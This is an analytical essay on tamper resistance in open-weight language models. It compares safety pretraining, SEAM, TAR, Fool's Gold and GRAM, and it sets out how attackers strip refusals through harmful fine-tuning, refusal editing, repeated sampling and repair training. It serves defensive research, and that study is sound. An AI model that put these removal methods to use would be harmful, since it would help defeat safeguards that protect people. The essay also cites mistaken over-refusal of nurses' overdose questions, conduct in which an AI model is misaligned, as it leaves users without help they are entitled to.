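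The evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that safety pretraining, here meaning filtering, may add little or no resistance to tampering. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models narrowed from 14.7 points to 6.0 but did not close. With only 100 questions, the remaining gap could be due to chance, but if the gap had closed, that could have been due to chance too. The attack was also far smaller than EleutherAI's. And the researchers' argument requires comparing both models at their fastest, but they sped up only the filtered one.

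The experiment casts more doubt on counting steps. Whether a model withstands 10,000 steps depends on the model, the attack and how the weights are written. A developer could rewrite the weights to raise the number without making the model any safer, and an attacker could lower it again with almost no effort. Step counts for restoring capability have the same problem. If an entangled model took 5,000 steps to regain its arithmetic, an equivalent version might take 500. Removal loss measured before any repair is more reliable in this respect, because rewriting the weights doesn't change the model's answers. Counting the scarce data an attacker needs may also be more reliable than counting steps.

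In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) propose measuring safety and capability throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after. Every 100 steps, they multiply a safety score by a capability score, and they rate the model by the area under the curve. This distinguishes a model that stays safe for 400 steps from one that fails after 50. The repeated measurements also showed that models sometimes recover before getting worse again.

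But the area still depends on how much happens per step, so rewriting could change it. The score would also penalize an entangled model because its capability would fall along with its safety, even though that fall is the protection its developers hope for. To test entanglement, researchers would need to plot safety and capability as separate curves and continue both while the lost capability is restored.

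### What a cheap repair might miss

One reply supporters of entanglement have to the restoration objection is that a model may regain its benchmark scores before its other abilities. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B kept its MMLU score after they removed a large share of its layers, but it did worse on school mathematics and everyday common sense as soon as they removed any. In *LaCo* (2024), another pruning study, the training loss of two models fell sharply within about 250 steps of retraining, but one of them, Baichuan2-7B, improved on some benchmarks, got worse on others and ended with a slightly lower overall score.

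An attacker may also not know what to repair. *PASER* (2025) warns that retraining a pruned model on general instructions can miss the abilities that suffered most and make some worse. A repaired model might match the original on a knowledge test and still fail on a programming task that takes hours, where small errors accumulate. This is probably the best of the replies, because a capable model is most useful to a criminal on long tasks. It would be stronger if the lost ability were rare and dangerous, because text about weapons is much harder to find than arithmetic and the original model would refuse to supply it.

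Another reply is that an attacker with public web text could not repeat post-training, because developers spend heavily on it and often keep their data and methods private. But the attacker starts from a model that has already been through post-training, and can train it to imitate the original. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that imitating a strong source can restore a skill almost completely. They also tested reinforcement learning that used only right-or-wrong grades, with no good examples. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked models rarely produced a correct answer. Private post-training therefore seems a serious obstacle mainly for skills that are hard to demonstrate.

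If safety and competence share representations, repairing the model's competence might also restore its safe disposition, especially when the teacher is the original, well-behaved model. Huang and colleagues' finding that models relearn good behavior faster the second time makes this plausible. If the disposition did return, the attacker would have to remove it again, and might damage the model each time.

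There is little evidence that repairing a model's capability also brings back its safe disposition. Tice and colleagues saw no drift back toward earlier behavior when they gave their finished models harmless training, but nothing had been removed from those models first. Rosati and colleagues found that a small model tended to recover a task faster when it had learned that task later in an earlier round of training. If dispositions behave the same way, one from early pretraining might return more slowly than one from post-training. An attacker could also keep training the model to comply during the repair, which would work against the disposition's return.

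The most modest reply is that small obstacles still deter people. Someone who wants help with a fraud may not know how to retrain a model, and may give up if their edited version produces nonsense. That gives even the weak version of the claim some value, but only until somebody publishes a repaired model.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run the obvious test, which is to take a model that learned safety in pretraining, remove its safe behavior, and measure its capability after different amounts of repair.

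The closest result comes from *Beyond Safe Data*, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful examples. Attack success rose above 75 percent, as it did for an ordinary model, even though the researchers had mixed in a few of each model's own post-training examples as a simple safeguard. SafeLM can evidently lose most of its refusals, but attack success doesn't measure how much ability it lost with them or how much training would restore that ability. EleutherAI also attacked several versions of SafeLM and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

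Li and colleagues' own model, which learned to write safety judgments during pretraining, still had a low attack success rate after the same training. In their tests, they began each reply with a marker that prompts the model to write such a judgment. A company that runs the model on its own servers can require the marker, but someone with their own copy of the weights can leave it out.

A first test would need little computation. SafeLM has 1.7 billion weights, so repairing it with 300 million tokens would take about 3 hours on an H100 at the rate used above. Researchers could remove refusal from SafeLM and a matching ordinary model, then retrain both on the same ordinary text, checking throughout that the refusals had not returned. For comparison, they would also retrain a copy of each model with equally large damage from an unrelated cause. If SafeLM recovered more slowly than its copy,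 and the ordinary model did not recover more slowly than its own, that would be the first direct evidence that safety pretraining increases the training needed to restore the lost capability.

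## Building the link on purpose, and what it costs the developer

A developer who doubts that pretraining will tie safe behavior to capability can try to create the tie directly. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early version. During training, the method simulates someone adapting the model to a harmful task, then adjusts the starting weights so that the adaptation makes little progress. The researchers wanted to raise the computing, data and talent that an attacker needs while leaving the model fit for its intended use. Despite the name, they aimed only to make the model bad at learning the harmful task, not to destroy its general abilities under attack.

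### How SEAM makes harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, added the collapse. Their method, SEAM, has no connection with the test of web agents that shares its name. It gives a finished chat model 500 more training steps on three kinds of text: 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers, the same questions with refusals from GPT-4o, and 4,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Training tries to reduce

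L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β L_trap.

L_unlearn falls as the model gets worse at predicting the harmful answers. An attacker then needs more training steps to bring those answers back, which gives any damage more time to build up. L_unlearn could ruin the model if it grew too strong, so Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of the error, which weakens its effect on training as the error grows. L_refuse is the model's error in predicting the refusals. When the researchers left this term out, the model scored close to random guessing.

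L_trap creates the link. For any set of texts, the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the model's error fastest, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful answers and g_o the gradient for ordinary ones. L_trap is the cosine between them, so reducing it turns the two gradients against each other. When an attacker takes a training step of size η on harmful answers, the error on ordinary text changes by about

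−η (g_h · g_o) = −η ‖g_h‖ ‖g_o‖ cos(g_h, g_o).

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.1. If the cosine is 0.5, the attacker's step of harmful training lowers the error on ordinary text by 0.05. If the cosine is −0.5, the same step raises the error by 0.05, and further steps keep raising it for as long as the gradients stay opposed.

Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 new harmful examples at five strengths, 20 times each. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average score from 0 to 100, and capability is average accuracy on four general tests, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

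| Harmful fine-tuning | Harmfulness, ordinary | Capability, ordinary | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| Weakest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Second | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Third | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Fourth | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| Strongest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The ordinary model became harmful and lost almost none of its general ability. The SEAM model mostly kept refusing under the weaker attacks and lost its general ability under the stronger ones. After the fourth attack, it answered questions with strings of words such as "to", "the" and "and". When the researchers trained a version without L_trap, the attacks left its general ability largely intact, so this term causes the collapse. A developer can evidently make harmful fine-tuning damage general ability, as step 2 of the argument requires.

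The protection was less complete in newer models. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model ends with harmfulness above 10 and capability above 30. By that standard, one attack succeeded against the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model (harmfulness 12.6, capability 35.5) and another against the 3-billion-weight one (17.5 and 40.4). Both harmfulness scores were still far below the score of about 78 that the same attacks produced in the undefended versions.

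In theory, attackers should also be able to avoid the trap, because unless the two gradients are exactly opposed, some small change to the weights improves the model on both harmful and ordinary text. Wang and colleagues tested attacks that trained on both at once. When they gave ordinary text the most weight they tried, harmfulness ended at 9.4 and capability at 44.6, compared with 3.1 and 42.7 for the same attack without ordinary text. The defense held, though they leave attacks designed to preserve capability to future work.

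They also tried to repair a collapsed model, which is rarely done with models whose safety and capability are linked. They trained it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, which by their estimate took 50 times as much compute as the attack. Its capability score rose from 24.5 to 25.8 at best. They suggest that a full repair might take as much compute as training from scratch, but the experiment is too small to establish that. If the examples averaged 200 tokens, they contained only 2 million tokens of distinct text, while Gromov and colleagues used at least 164 million to repair pruned models. In any case, an attacker whose copy collapses can try another method on the original download.

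### Keeping the safeguard in place

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, set out to make safeguards survive fine-tuning instead of making the model fail. Their method, TAR, looks for starting weights θ that minimize

λ₁ · (average of L_safety(attack(θ))) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

The first part simulates 64-step fine-tuning attacks and measures how unsafe the model is afterwards. The second part penalizes errors on ordinary text and any drift in the model's internal representations of it. The λ values set the balance between the two.

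How long the resistance lasted depended on the measure of safety used in training. Henderson and colleagues had trained their model to maximize the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of this, the model resisted only the first few steps of an attack. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, and the resistance lasted through the whole simulated attack.

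On the biology questions of WMDP, the original Llama 3 8B model scored 70.5 percent and the TAR version 28.1 percent. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR version averaged 35.2 percent, while the best of the older methods averaged 61.3 percent. But four of the 26 attacks raised the TAR version's score to 60 percent or more.

TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 points across its versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A version that protected refusals gained less protection. Attacks on it succeeded 63.9 percent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model, and its score on a ten-point test of conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3. While SEAM is meant to impose a loss on the attacker, TAR leaves the developer and every honest user with a less capable model before anyone attacks.

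### What outside tests found

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav applied both defenses to Llama 3.1 8B and then edited out its refusals. They measured compliance with three standard sets of harmful requests and capability on MMLU.

| Model | Compliance after edit (%) | MMLU before edit | MMLU after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85 to 97 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
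| SEAM | 73 to 96 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| TAR | 26 to 62 | 47.4 | 48.4 |

SEAM lowered the model's score by 5 points, and the attacker's edit lowered it by only 1.5 more. The same kind of edit lowered the ordinary model's score by 1 point, so deliberately linking safety to capability added only 0.5 points to the loss from removing the safe behavior. TAR was more resistant to the edit, but it had already lowered the score by 20.6 points, and the edited TAR model scored slightly higher than the unedited one.

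In these compliance figures, a request counts as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the edit worked on it, whereas the MMLU scores come from a single version chosen in advance. When Kuo and colleagues allowed only one version, SEAM's compliance ranged from 8 to 84 percent across the three sets, so the model they tested on MMLU may still have refused many requests. TAR's compliance on one set is 33 percent in the paper's main comparison and 77 percent in a second analysis.

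Wang and colleagues had found the same weakness in their own SEAM model. Refusal editing succeeded against it 98 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the ordinary model. Adding more varied refusals, similar to the explained refusals that Abu Shairah and colleagues used, reduced the success rate to 36 percent.

SEAM fails because its objective ties competence to the gradient of harmful answers, so an edit that doesn't follow this gradient doesn't trigger the loss of competence. SEAM links general ability to one way of removing refusal, but leaves refusal itself about as separable from that ability as before. It therefore doesn't meet step 3, which requires a large loss under every method.

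*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at a 2026 ICML workshop, extends the point to safety pretraining. It tests an ordinary Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM. It reports that changing their prompts or internal representations, without any training, substantially increased harmful responses. This weakens the case that Agnihotri and colleagues made for SafeLM, whose refusals mostly survived the one edit they tried. A defense built against fine-tuning can fail against a simpler change, so how well it resists fine-tuning is poor evidence of how much capability an attacker would lose.

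Kuo and colleagues also tried training models against the edit. In a small Gemma model, this reduced compliance after editing from 93 to 49 percent, but the model refused 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none. In the larger Llama model, the training did not protect against harmful fine-tuning. They conclude that defenses that suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge in place will remain vulnerable to simple attacks.

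### Letting refusal go and spoiling the answers

Mark Russinovich of Microsoft accepts that attackers will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the result useless to them. In *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a model learns to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous requests once someone has edited out its refusals. Training repeatedly simulates this edit, and while the edit is applied, the model learns from answers in which a critical detail has been falsified. Without the edit, the model is still trained to refuse, and it stays close to its original behavior on harmless requests.

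A small experiment shows that training can make a behavior appear almost only after a model is edited. Russinovich taught a model to produce a harmless marker phrase. When the model learned the phrase under the simulated edit, it used the phrase in 0.55 percent of replies before a real edit and 99.98 percent afterwards. With ordinary training, it used the phrase in 78.31 percent of replies before the edit and 0.14 percent afterwards.

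Seven of the eight models in the main test met the targets that Russinovich set beforehand. After their refusals were removed, 51 to 90 percent of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, according to an automatic judge. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same treatment. General knowledge and mathematics scores for the released models stayed about the same.

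Unlike SEAM's, this link ties refusal to one narrow ability, giving correct answers to hazardous requests, and a general benchmark wouldn't detect the loss of that ability. In Qwen3-14B, the edited model stated 16 percent of the critical details correctly, compared with about 52 percent without the defense. Further training on harmless laboratory protocols, an easy way to attempt repair, didn't raise this share, probably because harmless text doesn't contain the missing facts. It did make the answers vaguer, which reduced fatal errors. When Russinovich supplied hazardous information from outside, the share rose to 38 percent.

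Repeated questioning also weakens the defense. By combining 64 answers to each request, Russinovich reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of requests with Qwen3-14B and 62.5 percent with Qwen3.5-27B. The defense has no effect if a prompt alone gets past the refusals, and it fails if a clean copy of the same model is already public. All of these results come from Russinovich's own tests, and an earlier defense, SEAM, looked strong until researchers tried attacks it wasn't designed to resist.

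A deliberately wrong procedure isn't necessarily safe. In an audit, 6.9 percent of the defended models' outputs might have made the danger worse, compared with 1.3 percent of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Russinovich also warns that confident falsehoods could reach people who modify open-weight models for innocent reasons or download a version someone else has modified, as people often do. The clean version of gpt-oss-20b already gave specific wrong answers to harmless laboratory questions about 5 percentage points more often than before.

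### Correcting a disposition that turns out to be wrong

Suppose a developer discovers that its model refuses nurses' questions about overdoses. To correct this, the developer has to train the model to answer questions it has learned to treat as harmful, which is also what an attacker does. The training's effect on the weights doesn't depend on who does it or why. If removing a refusal damages the model, correcting a mistaken refusal may damage it too, and so may correcting a disposition that is outdated or was harmful from the start.

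Ordinary fine-tuning seems less of a problem, at least with SEAM. After fine-tuning on four harmless tasks, Wang and colleagues' defended model scored within 1.5 points of the undefended one on three of them and 3.3 points higher on the fourth. Training it on sensitive but harmless questions cut its rate of mistaken refusals from 16 to 8 percent without reducing its general ability.

SEAM can also respond to kinds of harmful data that it wasn't built with. Wang and colleagues built one version using only half of their harm categories and attacked it with the other half. Under the strongest attack, its capability still fell from 50.9 to 26.6. This is useful against attackers, but a toxicology laboratory or a team that analyzes malware might set off the same collapse, because its legitimate training data could resemble the harmful examples. Installing SEAM also lowers capability before any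 attack. Average capability fell by 0.8 points in Llama 2 but by 6.3 in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, which is more than Tice and colleagues' models lost from alignment pretraining.

A developer can undo SEAM by returning to a copy saved before the extra 500 steps. After safety pretraining, no such copy exists if the safety data was present from the start. If the developer added that data after 20 percent of pretraining, as in one of Sam and colleagues' experiments, it could return to that point but would have to repeat the other 80 percent. So the more deeply a disposition is built in, the harder it is for the developer to fix a mistake, and supporters of entanglement want attackers to face that same difficulty.

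Mistakes are likely, because developers write their rules for the near future. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior cover the next zero to three months, and that Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. Forethought argues that these provisional choices may still govern much more capable systems. Later models learn from text that earlier models wrote and from what people write about those earlier models. Companies avoid reopening decisions that many departments had to agree on, customers build software around existing behavior, and the public comes to expect it.

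Most of this inertia comes from outside the weights, so it would exist even if safe behavior were easy to remove. Entanglement would add a technical obstacle to the social ones. Forethought thinks that narrow, easily noticed behaviors are probably not hard to retrain, but that abstract attitudes and goals could be. A rule about overdose questions is a narrow behavior, while a model's willingness to accept human correction is an abstract attitude, and one of Forethought's main examples of something developers may later want to change. Forethought recommends that developers prepare by writing alternative guidelines, building the training data and tests for them, and trying them in models for internal use.

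Some persistence is desirable. Forethought points out that if the public expects AI systems to be politically impartial, a company or government would find it harder to make them partisan without anyone noticing. But a developer has to decide which dispositions to make persistent before it knows how they will work in more capable models.

### Making knowledge removable instead

The opposite approach is to keep parts of a model separate so that a developer can remove them cleanly. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to dual-use knowledge, which can serve both good and harmful purposes. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but in the main experiment the rest of the network learns from it only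 half the time. Much of the specialized knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can delete the module to remove that knowledge, and can give a trusted laboratory a version that still has it.

They measure what remains by comparison with an ordinary model:

compute ratio = (ordinary training needed to match the tested model) / (all of the ordinary model's training).

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the tested model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through training. Removing the module doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because the model's general knowledge of language and science still helps it predict the text.

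In a test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it kept, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. The score on one deleted topic fell to 0.61, compared with 0.65 under filtering. In a more realistic test, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Its results closely matched those of filtering, and it was about as resistant to a small amount of fine-tuning on the deleted subjects. GRAM needed one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering needed five.

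GRAM did much better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. The ratio on deleted subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module starts to specialize, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabeled text. The gap between kept and deleted knowledge widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

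This protection works by keeping the model ignorant, and it doesn't make the model honest or willing to refuse. A developer could perhaps put a disposition in a module too, which would make it easy to replace, but anyone with the weights could then delete it. Removable modules therefore suit knowledge that a developer wants to withhold from most users, but not safe behavior in an open-weight model, which an attacker shouldn't be able to remove.

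Entanglement would also hinder GRAM. Roland and colleagues say that if dangerous abilities overlap too much with useful ones, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. They also don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation or erode it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model.

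### Who can afford a correction

Supporters of durable safety can reply that durability hinders attackers more than it hinders the developer. The developer has the original training data, saved copies of the model and a large supply of computing power, and most attackers have none of these. Let K_d be the resources the developer needs to change a disposition while keeping the model useful, and K_a the resources an attacker needs to do the same. The developer can do anything an attacker can and more, so K_d should be no higher than K_a. A durable disposition is worthwhile if the developer has the resources to change it and attackers don't.

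How well this works depends on the size of the model. Tice and colleagues could replace one of their models entirely for about $35,000, which puts an upper limit on K_d, but plenty of attackers could raise that much too. Far fewer could afford to repeat the training of a frontier model, so there the advantage is real. But a larger model also costs the developer more to train, and the developer may have to pay more than once. If a company revised its rules every three months and had to repeat pretraining each time, it would pay for pretraining four times a year. Most revisions are probably narrow enough to avoid this, if Forethought is right about narrow behaviors.

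Delay is another drawback. Forethought argues that if AI systems begin to improve very quickly, even a short wait could leave much more capable models running on the old rules. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can release a corrected version but can't recall the copies that people already have.

The reply also leaves out other users of open-weight models. A hospital that needs frank answers about overdoses has no access to the original training data and perhaps a few thousand dollars for computing. Changing the model would cost it about as much as it would cost an attacker. The developer could correct the model for the hospital, but only if it knew about the problem and thought the correction was worth the expense.
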